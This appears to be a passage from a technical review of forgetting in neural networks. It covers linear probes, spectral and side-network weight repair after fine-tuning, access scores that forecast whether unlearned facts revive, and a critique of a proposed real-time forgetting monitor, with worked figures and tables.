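Here f_a and f_b are the network before and after it learns new tasks, X is the old task's data, W_a and W_b are the best linear classifiers for the two networks, and T is accuracy. If training only shuffles the features that feed into the output layer, the old output layer applies its weights to the wrong features and accuracy drops sharply. But a new linear classifier does as well as before, so representation forgetting is zero.

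In one experiment, an image classifier learned ten groups of ten categories, one group after another. Its accuracy on the first group fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe trained at the end reached 64.8%. In a network four times as wide, the final accuracy was almost the same (21.2%), but the probe reached 70.5%. So the wider network had kept more usable information, which its final accuracy did not show. The title of a later paper on replay, *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), describes the same pattern ("heads" are output layers).

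A probe is trained on labelled examples of the old task, so its score can reflect what it learned from them as well as what the network retained. In a version of the experiment where the data arrived as a single stream, the network reached only 18.6% on the first group right after learning it. At the end of the sequence, a probe scored 39.8% on that group. The probe can't simply have recovered the network's earlier performance, which was never that high. A natural control would be a probe on a network that had learned only the other nine groups, since features for recognising some objects often help with others.

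Probes can also miss knowledge, because they read what the network computes for a given input, not what its weights store. If an early layer no longer recognises a person's name, later layers may never retrieve the birthday, so a probe on those layers would not detect it, even if the weights that link the name to the birthday are unchanged. A linear probe can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. A low probe score, like a failed re-adaptation, therefore does not prove that the knowledge is lost.

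When the facts are independent, it is easy to keep the probe from learning the answers itself. For example, it can be trained to read birth months from the hidden states for half of the people and tested on the other half. If none of the model's knowledge of the birth months survived, the probe would be right about one time in twelve.

### Repairing the weights without old data

Researchers who have the original checkpoint can undo part of the fine-tuning directly. Palit and colleagues did this in OLMo 2 by removing the strongest direction of each weight change. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) instead keep the strongest directions and remove the rest.

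For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones:

Δ = W_fine-tuned − W_original

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Δ into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Abro and Tahir assume that a few strong patterns carry the new task and that the many weak ones are noise from training on small random batches. They take their cut-off from a result about random matrices. For a square matrix, it is

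cut-off ≈ 2.858 × median singular value

If the singular values are 12, 5, 1.3, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the median is 1.0 and only the first two patterns are kept. Adding them back to the original weights gives the repaired model.

The experiment covered two small models, each fine-tuned separately on seven tasks and tested on nine other benchmarks. Scores fell by at least three points in 30 of the 126 cases. In these cases, the repair reversed 80.9% of the drop on average, while the models kept 97.3% of their accuracy on the new task. The largest drop followed medical training, which reduced Qwen3.5-4B's score on school arithmetic from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair reversed 87.6% of that drop.

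The repair also restored some safety behaviour without using any refusals, so it avoids the main weakness of the ten-refusal experiment. In one Llama model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 88% to 75.5% after fine-tuning, and the repair raised them to 84%. In a Qwen model, refusals of harmless requests had risen from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair reduced them to 4.0%.

This result shows that one set of weights can hold both the new skill and most of the old performance, so learning the new task didn't require most of the damage. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights still contained the old abilities, because the repair uses the original weights, which contained all of them.

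This result also doesn't show that noise caused the damage. Mixing the original and fine-tuned weights reversed 76.3% of the drop, almost as much as the spectral method did. The spectral method had a clearer advantage in keeping the incidental gains that fine-tuning had produced on other benchmarks, retaining 73.1% of them compared with 55.8% for mixing. Perhaps almost any move back towards the original weights reverses some of the damage, which would explain why removing the strongest patterns and removing the weakest can both work.

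Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and add a small side network that corrects the last hidden state:

h_repaired = h + λ(x) · h_side

The gate λ(x) should be close to 1 for general prompts and close to 0 for prompts from the domain the model was fine-tuned on. The researchers trained a side network for each of several fine-tuned models, using general questions with answers. They then trained a generator network to produce such side networks based on how fine-tuning had shifted a model's hidden states on general prompts. For a model fine-tuned on a new domain, the generator could produce a repair from 150 prompts without answers and without further training.

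With this repair, six models from new domains reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of their score in their own domain. Based on the published scores, the damaged models were already at about 82% before the repair, so it reversed only about 62% of the drop.

Some of this improvement was probably new ability. Fine-tuning had lowered one Qwen2.5 model's average only from 63.3 to 63.1, yet the repair raised it to 66.7, probably because the generator had learned from side networks trained on general questions with answers. The repair needs no old data for each new model, but the method as a whole does. When Tang and colleagues used one shared side network for all the Qwen models, the average fell by only 2.24 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the damage to a particular model. The damage may have been similar in every model, or the side network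 may have given them all the same extra skill.

### Forecasting recovery from hidden states

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested whether a measurement made on a model before re-adaptation predicts its recovery. They examined 398 publicly available models that had unlearned some of the invented authors in TOFU through eight methods, then retrained a selection of them.

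Their measurement uses the Jacobian lens, a way of translating a hidden state from the middle of a network into words. One could apply the model's output matrix to the hidden state directly, but middle and final layers may represent the same word differently. The Jacobian lens first estimates how the later layers would transform the hidden state:

word scores = W_U · Norm(J h)

Here h is the hidden state, J is the average effect of a small change in h on a later layer, Norm is the model's usual normalization, and W_U is the output matrix.

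Song and colleagues gave each model questions that pointed to a forgotten author without containing the answer. They kept only the questions for which the model's reply didn't contain any part of the author's name. A question counted as accessible if part of the name was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers and positions they checked. The access score compares the share of accessible questions, A, with two reference models:

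access score = (A_unlearned − A_retain-only) / (A_original − A_retain-only)

The retain-only model was trained on the same data without the forgotten authors, so it is a control that never learned about them. If A is 70% for the original model, 10% for the retain-only model and 40% for the unlearned model, the access score is (40 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 0.5.

Of the 398 models, 85% had more access than the retain-only model, and the median access score was 0.69. Scores differed greatly by method, with a median of 0 for NPO and 1 for a method that trains models to say they don't know the answer. A model trained to say this no longer gives the name, but by this measure the name is as accessible inside it as before.

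For the forecast, the researchers retrained models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, as Deeb and Roger had done with separate facts. An answer counted as revived if its overlap with the correct text rose from below half of the original model's level to at least half. The researchers retrained the retain-only model in the same way and subtracted its revival rate to get the excess revival. If 40% of the answers revived in an unlearned model and 5% in the retain-only model, the excess revival would be 35 points.

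| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Access score and excess revival, all retrained models | +0.35 |
| The same, among models unlearned by the same method | +0.45 |
| The same, with words from the answers added to the names | +0.71 |
| Access score and number of steps to recover | −0.70 |
| Access score and recovery, only models that passed the forgetting test | +0.18 |

Models with higher access scores recovered more and much faster. This association fell only slightly, from +0.35 to +0.33, after correcting for the models' scores on ordinary tests of forgetting and usefulness. Access scores predicted recovery least well for models that seemed to have forgotten successfully, which is where the prediction would be most useful.

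The test also failed to predict which individual facts would revive. Song and colleagues calculated how often a revived fact had scored higher beforehand than a fact that stayed suppressed. Guessing would give 50%, and the version of the test they had fixed in advance gave 50.4%. The best of the other measures they tried, the probability of the correct answer, gave only 58.2%.

They suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts and that retraining on a few facts reopens it. The score might then measure how badly the route is blocked, and which facts come back might depend on chance in the retraining. This blockage resembles the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found. More simply, the score for a single fact may be mostly noise, which averages out over many questions.

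### Training against the score

If a high access score predicts recovery, a developer might try to prevent recovery by training the model to lower that score. Song and colleagues penalized access during unlearning. They also measured deletion depth separately, by replacing parts of a model's internal activity and observing the effect on its output. The table compares the results with those for models trained without the penalty.

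| Model | Access score | Deletion depth | Answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28% |
| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 35% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 39% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 70% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0% |

The penalty lowered the access score from 0.67 to 0.55, but more of the answers came back after retraining, and deletion depth barely changed. Training with the penalty had apparently made the names harder to detect with the lens without removing the knowledge. Because the score fell so little, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training brought it close to zero.

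The table also shows why an access score is hard to interpret alone. The model without a penalty and the shallow gradient-difference model had similar access scores (0.67 and 0.62), but 28% of the answers revived in the first and 80% in the second. Deletion depth separates these two models much better.

### Detecting spurious forgetting during training

*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a monitor that would classify a drop in performance as spurious or real while fine-tuning is still running. The monitor combines how closely the model's output matches the correct answer at each token, how similar the old and new hidden states are, and how large the training gradients are. Wang reports that it identifies the type of forgetting correctly in 86.2% to 90.6% of cases.

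This accuracy depends on how Wang labelled the cases. Wang produced "spurious" forgetting by freezing the bottom 30% of the layers, although Zheng and colleagues had used freezing to prevent it, and "true" forgetting by training for ten epochs with very little old data. The monitor may therefore have learned to distinguish light from heavy training, which change hidden states by different amounts, rather than to detect whether any knowledge survived. The paper reports recovery times of 9 to 13 seconds for the "spurious" cases and 115 to 168 seconds for the "true" ones. Performance came back in under three minutes even in the "true" cases, but without a control that had never learned the material, we can't tell how much of that recovery was new learning.

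The output measure has a similar problem. It compares the model's output with the correct answer, so it falls whenever performance falls, whatever the cause.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. For one model, the paper gives an accuracy of 88.4%, a false-positive rate of 3.2% and a false-negative rate of 4.1%. With only two types of forgetting, the overall error rate must lie between those two rates, so accuracy should be about 96%. Several entries in the reference list have "[Author]" where the names should be.

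These results don't show that the monitor works. To test it properly, researchers would need to record its forecasts during ordinary fine-tuning, re-adapt the models, and compare the forecasts with how much performance recovers on held-out items. They would also need to include, as a control, material the models never learned.
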